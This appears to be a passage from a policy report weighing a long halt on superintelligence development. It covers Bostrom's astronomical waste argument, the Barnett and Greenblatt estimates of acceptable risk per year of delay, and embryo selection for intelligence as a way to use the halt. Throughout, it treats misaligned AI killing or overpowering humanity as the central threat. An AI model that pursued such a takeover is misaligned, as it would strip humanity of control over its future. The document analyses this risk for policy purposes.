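The best-known version of the argument, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), begins with a reason to hurry, an estimate of how many lives humanity loses for every second it delays settling other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that very advanced computers could draw enough power from each star to perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

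For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also made an estimate assuming ten billion ordinary humans around each star. That estimate still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even for a utilitarian, who wants the total amount of wellbeing to be as large as possible and might therefore put faster technology first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years, and more if the stars last longer.

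By the same reasoning, the expected benefit of a halt of *D* years equals the loss from delay if the halt lowers the risk of extinction by about *D*/*T*, where *T* is how many years the future would otherwise last. For a thirty-year halt and a billion-year future, the required reduction is 3 in 100 million.

Bostrom's argument concerns both the lives lost to delay and the future that extinction would destroy. According to the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use his title as a phrase now usually mean the future lost to extinction.

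### How much depends on a long future

Bostrom says that the conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. People who value friendship or achievement should agree, as long as they think that each extra good life adds as much value as the last and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He adds that some discounting of the future would make no difference, but this is true only of very low rates. If the yearly benefits stay constant, at a discount rate of 0.1% even an endless future is worth only as much as 1,000 undiscounted years. One percentage point of risk is then worth ten years of delay rather than ten million, and at a discount rate of 1% it is worth one year.

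Continuing danger has a similar effect. If humanity still faced a 1% risk of extinction each century after a successful launch, it would survive for 10,000 years on average, and avoiding one percentage point of launch risk would be worth a delay of about 100 years. Thorstad, who doubts the "time of perils" argument, thinks reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if the present danger is brief and the later risk is very low. In a summary of his argument, "brief" means less than 50 centuries and "very low" means less than 1% a century. He is unconvinced, for instance, that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Superintelligence might make the later risk very low, and the launch rule Binder derived in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes it would.

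These doubts matter much more for tiny reductions in risk than for large ones. Even if humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century after the launch, cutting the risk from the launch itself by one percentage point would still be worth ten years of delay. A halt that cut that risk from 20% to 2% would then be worth far more than thirty years of delay.

Such tiny reductions in risk are little use in practice, because nobody can tell whether a halt would lower the risk by 3 in 100 million. A halt might lower it by many percentage points, or raise it by several if the halt collapsed into a race. On Ord's estimates, thirty years of waiting would also add about 2.7% of background risk. If launching now carries a 20% risk, the halt would have to lower that to about 17.8% just to offset the risk of other disasters during the wait.

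### Rushing may lose the benefits too

Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on distant generations. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that anyone who rushes to get the benefits of superintelligence will get "nothing, and worse than nothing". They still want humanity to build it one day, so they reject the choice between gambling now and giving up the benefits forever.

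Supporters of delay accept that people would die waiting for a safe superintelligence, but they say one built in a hurry would kill the same people. They think the sick and dying have a better chance if humanity holds back and puts its effort into gene therapy, cancer vaccines and specialised medical AI.

This argument is convincing if disaster is nearly certain, because an early launch would then probably bring no benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that "now or never" is a false choice, but someone who puts the risk at 20% still has to decide whether a safer launch is worth the wait.

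### Delay is permanent for those who die waiting

Humanity can end a halt, but that won't bring back the people who died during it. At the rising death rate used earlier, about 2.3 billion people now alive would die in a thirty-year halt. For those whom only superintelligence would have saved, the delay is as irreversible as extinction. An 85-year-old might die from a failed launch or during a long wait, but the failed launch would also kill her grandchildren, who could survive the wait.

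Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. That is terrible, but he thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without outweighing everything else. If some people now alive might live that long, they have much more to lose from extinction, but also from delay. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance that someone will live that long below about 1%. People who hold the person-affecting view must therefore balance safety against speed, as Bostrom tried to do in his 2026 timing models.

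Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that doctors could make these deaths less final by preserving people's brains, because a later superintelligence might be able to revive them. They think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. But nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain, and whether preservation is the better choice again depends on how dangerous a launch would be. If an early launch has a 5% chance of going well, a dying person should prefer preservation if it has more than a 5% chance of working. If the launch has an 80% chance, preservation would need to be more than 80% likely to work.

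### If waiting does not make AI safer

Barnett mostly disputes step 4 of the argument, since he expects even a long, well-timed delay to barely change the risk. If he is right, a halt loses decades of benefits, adds background risk and gains almost nothing.

The one exception is if superintelligence is going to kill everyone whenever it arrives, because postponing it would at least give people more time to live. Someone who expected to die from AI in ten years would have 50% more time left with a five-year pause. Barnett agrees that this would be a good reason to delay an asteroid, but says AI is different because it could also save lives.

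Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated these questions with Barnett online, thinks ordinary people would be quite cautious about launching advanced AI. He guesses that, if waiting never made the launch any safer, someone with common-sense values who cared about people now alive would put it off forever rather than kill more than about 5% to 20% of them in expectation. He is unsure of these numbers, but they are far below the 97% risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy in Bostrom's simplest model.

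Greenblatt also estimates that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, because it would allow much more safety work. If he is right, the case for a short pause is strong, but there would be less risk left to remove by extending it for decades.

### A halt that never ends

Step 1 of the argument assumes that the halt will end. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth can achieve, so a permanent halt could be one. But it might not be, because humanity might still settle other planets and cure many diseases with human scientists and weaker AI.

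The asymmetry between extinction and delay disappears if a permanent halt is as bad as extinction. Suppose a thirty-year halt would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 2%. The halt would then improve humanity's prospects only if the chance of it becoming permanent were below about 18%. If it would lower the risk only to 15%, that chance would have to be below 6%.

Both limits are probably too strict, because a permanent halt would be less bad than extinction. People would go on living roughly as they do now, and any generation could in principle lift the halt. But supporters of a halt can't treat the risk of it becoming permanent as minor if they also say that the long-run future matters more than anything else.

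### Would AI successors be as valuable as humans?

Barnett also objects to step 2. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, an AI that killed or overpowered humanity might build a civilisation of its own. That civilisation could spread through the galaxy and include enormous numbers of minds with good lives. A utilitarian counts everyone's wellbeing equally, whatever they are made of, so human extinction would not necessarily make the future worthless. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species, not on utilitarianism.

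He doesn't deny that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But every generation eventually dies and leaves the world to new people, and he isn't convinced that AI successors would be much worse than human ones. If the distant future looks about equally good either way, the choice depends only on the interests of people now alive. He thinks developing AI faster is better for them unless the risk of extinction is high.

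Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, that a misaligned AI would cause great suffering, or that AIs would care less about wellbeing than humans do. He objects that supporters of delay rarely make these arguments, and that many of them hold theories of mind on which AIs probably would be conscious. He thinks we should suspend judgement about whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, because we know so little about what one would be like.

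Barnett's critics reply that he makes a strong claim without much evidence when he treats AIs and our children as comparable. They say our children will share many of our values because they share our genes and culture, while an AI might share almost none. Barnett answers that developers train AI on human writing, so its values would not be arbitrary. Some critics accept that they favour humanity in particular and see no reason to apologise for it, and most people would probably agree with them.

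Even on utilitarian terms, Barnett's argument requires AI successors to be, on average, fully as valuable as humans. If an AI civilisation were 99% as good as a human one, a takeover would lose only 1% of the future's value, but on Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. Not knowing whether AIs can have good lives is also a reason to wait. It would be sensible to find out before they replace us, because the replacement would be permanent, though thirty years might not be long enough to settle what consciousness is.

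### How much risk is a year of delay worth?

In their debate, Barnett and Greenblatt tried to estimate how much extra existential risk people should accept to get the benefits of AI one year sooner. Their answers, and another participant's, ranged from 0.002% to about 1%.

If the only harm from delay is that people die in the meantime, Greenblatt thinks a year's delay is justified if it reduces existential risk by 0.002 percentage points. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, so he apparently considers an existential catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. This gives the future a lot of weight, but far less than "Astronomical Waste" does, where a reduction of only about one in a billion would justify a year's delay.

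His figure rises to 0.1% when he includes outside shocks, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic. He imagines a government that is already delaying AI and working hard to make it safe. He thinks there is about a 1% chance each year of a shock that leaves AI in less careful hands, which could greatly increase the danger. He therefore attributes almost all of the risk from waiting to these shocks.

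Another participant thought 0.1% was far too high. They would be very surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year earlier, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01%. Once Greenblatt explained that he was including shocks, they agreed his figure made sense. He wasn't sure governments are that careful, since they seem to accept large, reducible risks from nuclear weapons.

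Barnett thinks common-sense values imply a figure closer to 1% than to 0.1%. People spend heavily on healthcare and very little on preventing extinction, so he infers that they care mostly about those now alive. Greenblatt objected that people spend even less on research into ageing, which by the same reasoning would mean they don't much mind dying of old age. Barnett answered that much of medicine already treats the damage that builds up with age, and that campaigns against smoking do something similar. Greenblatt partly agreed, but still thought that people care much more about children and younger adults than about helping the old live to 130. For his own estimate of what common-sense values imply, also about 0.1%, Greenblatt took the 0.25% of Americans in their thirties who die each year and roughly halved it.

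The table shows what each figure implies for a long halt. The last column assumes that launching now carries a 20% risk, that safety work cuts this risk by 5% a year, and that people keep waiting only while each extra year removes enough risk to justify the delay.

| Extra risk worth accepting to save a year | Who suggested it | Cut in risk needed to justify 30 years | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
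| 0.002% | Greenblatt, without outside shocks | 0.06 points | 121 years |
| 0.01% | Another participant, for society | 0.3 points | 90 years |
| 0.1% | Greenblatt, with outside shocks | 3 points | 45 years |
| About 1% | Barnett, for common-sense values | 30 points | 1 year |

At 0.1% or below, a thirty-year halt is easy to justify if safety work makes steady progress. At 1%, a halt that long is impossible to justify unless the risk starts above 30%. The 1% figure is slightly more than the share of people who die each year, so it gives no weight to humanity's future beyond the lives of people now alive. Even the 1% figure would justify a wait of about 18 years if the risk started at 50% instead of 20%.

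A critic of the 1% figure pointed out that a society which accepted that much risk every year for faster progress would probably be extinct within a century. Someone replied that superintelligence may be the only technology that offers such a trade, so people would not face the choice repeatedly. The person who replied is very worried about AI, and thought that even the 1% figure would justify delaying vastly superhuman AI for about ten years, but not the much longer pause that MIRI wants.

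### The case for caution without the distant future

Governments can justify spending a lot on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show this with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans then works out as follows:

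- Each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

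About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost for them alone. The figure of 0.1 points is based on judgement, but the package would still break even at about 0.06. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points. With that figure and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This is good evidence that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but it is not an argument for a halt. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures and other things that would improve their lives. They also think the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would have governments demand extreme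 sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept that for long, so a democratic government could not base its policy on it.

Whether a thirty-year halt overshoots in this way depends on how much it lowers the risk. Under the figures used earlier to test Barnett's case for acceleration, a cut from 20% to 2% would save about twice as many lives as would be lost to the delay, so the halt would be justified. A cut from 2% to 1% would clearly save fewer lives than would be lost.

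Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much existential risk as one that put future generations first, because the most effective measures are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test. This is plausible for pandemics but may not be for AI, since MIRI thinks nothing short of a halt would be enough.

They would also let the public pay for the distant future if it wants to. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. A government could treat a halt the same way by asking how many years of benefits its citizens would give up for later generations.

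### How bad people think extinction is

Surveys offer some evidence about what citizens might say. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also destroys the future, should choose the second difference.

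| Version of the question | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

People seem to think first of the victims, and many give weight to the lost future only when somebody mentions it. Students at Oxford gave similar answers, with 37% finding extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one. The utopian version comes closest to what supporters of a halt hope for, but in it the future is certain to be wonderful if humanity survives, which nobody can guarantee.

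Barnett predicts that most people would rather everyone live another century in utopia and then die painlessly, with aliens taking over the Earth, than suffer two hellish years and a painful death so that other humans could replace them. He is very likely right, but the choice is so lopsided that we can learn little from it about whether people would wait thirty years for a safer launch.

In a newer set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction in the next century would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But a different group of Americans, asked to rank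 it against other problems, put it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should come first. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of its actual likelihood were 5% and 15%. The online surveys covered only 185 people in the United States and 143 in China, in 2022 and 2023. People may be more worried after the events of 2026. Still, these answers are far from the view that even a tiny cut in the risk outweighs everything else.

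That gap might exist because people haven't thought about how probabilities and stakes combine. Coleman and colleagues tested this by training some Americans for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do. Most learned the method, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did. The trained group's median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was also lower, at 5% compared with 12%. A short lesson is a weak test, but the result suggests that many people would still reject the asymmetry argument after hearing it explained.

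## Using the time to enhance human intelligence

Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than delay still needs a reason to expect waiting to make AI safer. One reason supporters of a long halt give is that a few decades are enough to raise people much better at alignment research than anyone alive today. The most developed enhancement methods work on embryos, so the halt would have to last until the children grew up.

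### Why smarter people might succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers are nowhere near solving alignment and, worse, couldn't tell whether they had, though they don't think the problem is unsolvable. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to make gold. In most fields people eventually discover such mistakes, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

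Supporters of enhancement hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellite clocks showed the effects it predicts, so it is possible to get a very hard problem right from little evidence. Enhanced people would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, which makes their motives much easier to understand than an AI's. They would only need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, not superintelligent themselves.

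Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancing human intelligence the most promising of several uses for a halt, but they say it is very uncertain to work. They say it can't run alongside an AI race, because even enhanced researchers might need years or decades for their work.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, gives broader arguments for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). One is a reversal test, a check for bias towards the status quo that Bostrom helped to devise:

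1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He acknowledges that this isn't a proof. The first premise looks the weakest, because a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build superintelligence, or never build it. It would also be worse at alignment, and it isn't obvious which effect would matter more.

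Benson-Tilsen's argument about ideas is stronger. People who only want to build a powerful AI can keep trying and learn from any failures they survive. Those trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they depend much more on understanding the problem beforehand, and extra brainpower should help them more. He also expects that millions of very gifted people would cure diseases and make the world richer, which would weaken the main public argument for building superintelligence. Their work would also reduce the benefits forgone during a halt, though only in its last years.

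### What embryo selection can do now

In ordinary IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and implant one or two of the embryos. Companies can now read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Companies selling embryo selection based on these scores include Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, 2026). Some, such as Orchid, calculate only health risks (Michigan Public, 2026), but Herasight and Nucleus also predict intelligence.

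*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The gain depends on the number of embryos and how much the predictions vary among siblings. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for this variation, which gives an average gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. The other figures in the middle column below use the same assumption. The last column uses a weaker score, which gives a gain of six points for the best of ten embryos.

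| Number of embryos | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain with the weaker score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 12.6 points |

A hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because each further improvement on the best one is rarer and smaller.

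The middle column is too optimistic for any existing genetic test. If a score explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ across a population, its standard deviation among siblings is roughly 15 × √(*R*²/2). To reach 7.5, the score would have to explain half of all differences in IQ, and real scores explain much less. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a simulation in which selection gained about three points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. The later *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a gain of six points from ten embryos, and reports that a person's IQ score differs by eight points on average when they retake the IQ test a month later. Comparing the gain with that difference is a little unfair to embryo selection, since retest errors would cancel out over many children and the gain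 would not.

Herasight claims that embryo selection can add six to nine IQ points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern calculated from data available in 2016 and 2017 that selecting from ten embryos could add at most about nine points, even if a genetic score captured the full effect of common genetic variants. He also found that much of the gain is lost during IVF, because the best embryo may not survive storage or may fail to implant.

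Some scores also partly reflect differences between families, which can't help parents choose between their own embryos. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that a score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the differences in attainment among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tests a new score on two groups of siblings and reports that its effects are direct and carry over between populations. If other researchers confirm that, it would answer part of the criticism.

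Gains of this size could make very intelligent people more common, though they would be unlikely to produce anyone smarter than von Neumann. If every child gained six points, about three and a half times as many would have an IQ above 145. If only one birth in fifty involved selection, the number would rise by about 5%.

### Methods that might do more

Repeating the selection could raise intelligence much further. Carl Shulman first described this method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

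1. Choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm, within about six months.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

Five rounds of selection with a gain of six IQ points each would add 30 points in two or three years. That is the low end of the 30 to 50 points that Benson-Tilsen calls strong enhancement. The gain might be smaller, since each round uses up some of the genetic differences that selection depends on. The children would also be less closely related to the couple raising them, and the process would need many donors or careful screening to avoid inbreeding.

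The main obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Lab-grown eggs would also help ordinary selection by giving parents hundreds of embryos to choose from. About a decade ago, Gwern wrote that researchers were starting to talk of having lab-grown eggs in 5 or 10 years. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight still describes them as a future priority, so progress seems to be at the slow end of that forecast.

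Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent carries. But each variant adds very little, so doctors would have to make many edits, and every edit might damage DNA elsewhere. The variants used in polygenic scores are also more common in intelligent people but don't always cause the difference. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

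A method that worked on adults would save about twenty years. In an *FAQ* on whether genetic enhancement would come too late, Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to adult methods if they had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that funding, he doubts they would be faster than genetic enhancement. Billions of living people provide evidence about which genes go with intelligence, but researchers have nothing comparable for brain implants or drugs. Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, the skull and the blood-brain barrier make the brain hard to reach, and researchers can't use animals to test whether a treatment makes people cleverer. He thinks researchers would need to run many experiments in sequence, each of which might take months or years.

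Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would work, but that it would be very dangerous, take longer than genetic methods and be extremely difficult. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. An emulation that could copy itself and think faster than any person would raise some of the same worries as AI. Emulation would probably also need a lot of computing power, which MIRI's treaty would restrict.

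### Adding up the calendar

Genetic enhancement takes decades even if the science goes well. One optimistic estimate, in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's companion post on the possible harms, is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The children then have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* allows at least 15 or 20 years for this, and a comment on *New cause area*, another post arguing for enhancement, says that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The table's figure for alignment time is a guess at what "years or decades" might mean.

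| Stage | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | 5 years | 10 years |
| Conception and birth | 1 year | 1 year |
| Growing up and training | 20 years | 25 years |
| Solving alignment | 5 years | 20 years |
| Total | 31 years | 56 years |

More money would shorten only the first stage, and regulators could easily lengthen it. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected regulators to watch a lightly modified generation grow up before allowing larger changes. He guessed that even gains of 20 or 30 points were about 50 years away, though he admitted he hadn't looked into it.

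Benson-Tilsen thinks a trial generation is probably unnecessary, because people already carry the genes in question and researchers can test most of the cell biology in animals. This argument addresses concerns about the genes well but is less reassuring about the procedure, because nobody has yet grown up from an embryo produced by several rounds of laboratory reproduction, and some harms might not appear until adulthood.

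### What a 35-year wait would have to achieve

Suppose the whole programme takes 35 years, near the faster end of that range, and lowers the transition risk to 5%. The results below were calculated for this report using formulas from Bostrom and Damon Binder.

In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, 42% of people now alive would survive the 35 years. On average, people would live 23 years before the launch and could expect another 0.42 × 0.95 × 1,400 years after it, for a total of about 578. Launching now gives (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years if the risk is *p*, so waiting is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 59%. If the death rate rises with age, which is more realistic, 67% of people would survive the wait and the threshold drops to about 35%.

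The threshold can be much lower if the only aim is humanity's survival. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 92% chance of surviving a 35-year wait and then a launch with a 5% risk, so waiting is better if launching now carries more than about an 8% risk. With a background risk of 1% a year, that chance falls to 67% and the threshold rises to 33%.

Enhancement might also fail. The last column assumes a 50% chance that it works and that, if it fails, the launch is as dangerous after 35 years as it is now.

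| Measure | Wait if launching now is riskier than, if enhancement works | The same, with an even chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, Bostrom's death rate | 59% | 73% |
| Years of life, rising death rate | 35% | 49% |
| Survival, background risk 0.1% a year | 8% | 11% |
| Survival, background risk 1% a year | 33% | 48% |

Someone who cares mostly about humanity's survival and thinks background risk is low can therefore support the plan even if it may well fail. For people now alive, the plan is worthwhile only if they are quite pessimistic about AI. All these figures assume that the halt lasts the full 35 years. If it has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about an even chance of lasting that long.

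### Is intelligence what is missing?

The plan assumes that alignment is unsolved because nobody is clever enough. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that this can't be the main problem. The reader supposed they had an IQ of 145 and first estimated that 11 million people have a higher one. Later estimates in the discussion ranged from about one million to 7.5 million. Almost none of the people above that IQ work on the dangers of AI, which suggests intelligence does little to help people see which problems matter.

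That is some evidence about how clever people choose their work, but not much about how well they would do at alignment. A government running a halt could offer them money and prestige to work on it. But deciding whether a superintelligence is safe to launch also takes good judgement, which brilliance doesn't guarantee. Von Neumann, one of the two people Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, is widely reported to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

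Benson-Tilsen grants that alignment may depend on patience, humility and wisdom, which are harder to measure than IQ and therefore harder to select for. He proposes enhancing enough people that some will have these qualities by chance. If one in a hundred enhanced children had the right character and one in ten of those chose to work on alignment, getting a hundred researchers would take 100,000 births.

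Another reader was more hopeful about small gains. Our species is only about 250,000 years old and probably not far above the minimum intelligence needed for a technological society, so raising average IQ by 20 or 30 points might make a large difference to the problems we can solve.

### Would enhanced people make AI more dangerous?

Enhanced people might also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) said it was unclear whether iterated embryo selection would help or hurt, because work on building AI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe.

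*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that moderately gifted people can speed up AI development, while alignment mainly needs extremely gifted ones. AI developers can try thousands of ideas, see quickly which ones work, and combine them. Alignment researchers more often make progress by learning why an approach fails, and newcomers have to understand most of the earlier failures before they can add anything. If this argument is right, today's embryo selection could make the problem worse even if stronger methods would help.

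A halt would block much of the harm by banning large training runs. But it would do less to stop theoretical work, which needs only ordinary computers and appeals to people who like hard puzzles. The first enhanced adults would also arrive at least 25 years into the halt, by which time better algorithms might have made ordinary computers much more dangerous.

Benson-Tilsen replies that cleverer researchers would find the danger easier to see and harder to rationalize away. The work would also become less respectable if many obviously brilliant people opposed it. This may be too hopeful, though. Amodei has warned publicly about the dangers of AI but still runs a company that builds it, partly because he thinks others would build it anyway, and greater intelligence would not remove that motive.

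### Ethics and politics

Many people will object to enhancement on principle. Fabo (2026), in *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, attacks even the tests that companies already sell. Merchant worries less that screening will create a genetic divide than that it will reshape social institutions. Parents choose screening freely, which is a real difference from twentieth-century eugenics, when governments sterilised people against their will. But a state programme to produce alignment researchers would give the government its own purpose in deciding which children are born. Those children couldn't consent to the plan, and it would be unfair to make them carry it out.

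Another difficulty is who should have access to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen assumes that it would be open to everyone, because he thinks limiting it to people with approved morals would be unfair and probably impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a power grab, but think it can be avoided if the enhanced researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. The two positions are compatible if the institution picks its staff from adults who were born under an open programme, though its selectors would still have to judge the motives of people more intelligent than themselves.

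Enhancement could also make the halt harder to maintain. If either China or the United States suspected the other of raising a generation of geniuses and not sharing the method, it might restart AI development to avoid falling behind. People who reject enhancement can still agree to shut down frontier AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but they would need some other idea of how the halt should end.

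### Safety research as the other way out

The *FAQ* compares a halt without a long-term plan to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. Critics of MIRI's treaty mostly agree that a halt needs an exit plan, but many would base it on safety research on advanced AI. They would keep building stronger systems as long as they were confident they could control them, study those systems, and use them to help with the research. Some would fall back on enhancing human intelligence if that research failed. The critics are also wary of any plan that needs governments to cooperate for thirty years. One said that such agreements often broke down in his group's war games.

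Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a well-timed pause of up to five years could halve the risk. The table uses his guess to make a rough comparison between a pause and enhancement. It uses the rising death rate and assumes that the pause lasts the full five years, that enhancement takes 35 years and cuts the risk to 5%, and that background risk is 0.1% a year.

| Risk of launching now | Chance of a good outcome, 5-year pause | Chance of a good outcome, 35-year wait | Expected years of life, 5-year pause | Expected years of life, 35-year wait |
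|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 92% | 1,215 | 915 |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 812 | 915 |

At a 20% risk, the longer wait raises humanity's chances by only two percentage points and lowers the life expectancy of people now alive by about 300 years. At an 80% risk, it improves both. Yudkowsky and Soares, who share MIRI's distrust of using AI to solve alignment, would also reject the assumption that a short pause halves the risk.

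One critic objects that MIRI's halt would slow this rival route, because safety researchers need computing power and capable models as well as time. If the halt began in late 2026 rather than in 2025, when MIRI published its draft, researchers would at least have much better models, provided that governments still let people use those models.

If people can solve alignment mostly by thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, losing access to new models is an acceptable tradeoff for the time to raise better thinkers. But if alignment needs experiments, enhanced researchers would need advanced models too. They would start their careers after 25 years without new ones, and their teachers would not have trained a large model since before the students were born.

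Governments could pursue both a halt and a genetics programme, since the programme needs no large AI models and, even at $1 billion, would cost far less than a halt. Benson-Tilsen argues that reaching a long-term solution a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. He thinks speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even without a halt. If the chance that someone builds dangerous AI is 5% each year, having a solution after 40 years instead of 50 lowers the total risk by about five percentage points. At 10% a year, it lowers the risk by about one point, because the disaster would probably have happened before year 40.

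The enhancement programme could therefore begin at once, while researchers continued safety work on the most capable models they could safely control. If the safety work succeeded first, governments could end the halt without waiting for the children to grow up.
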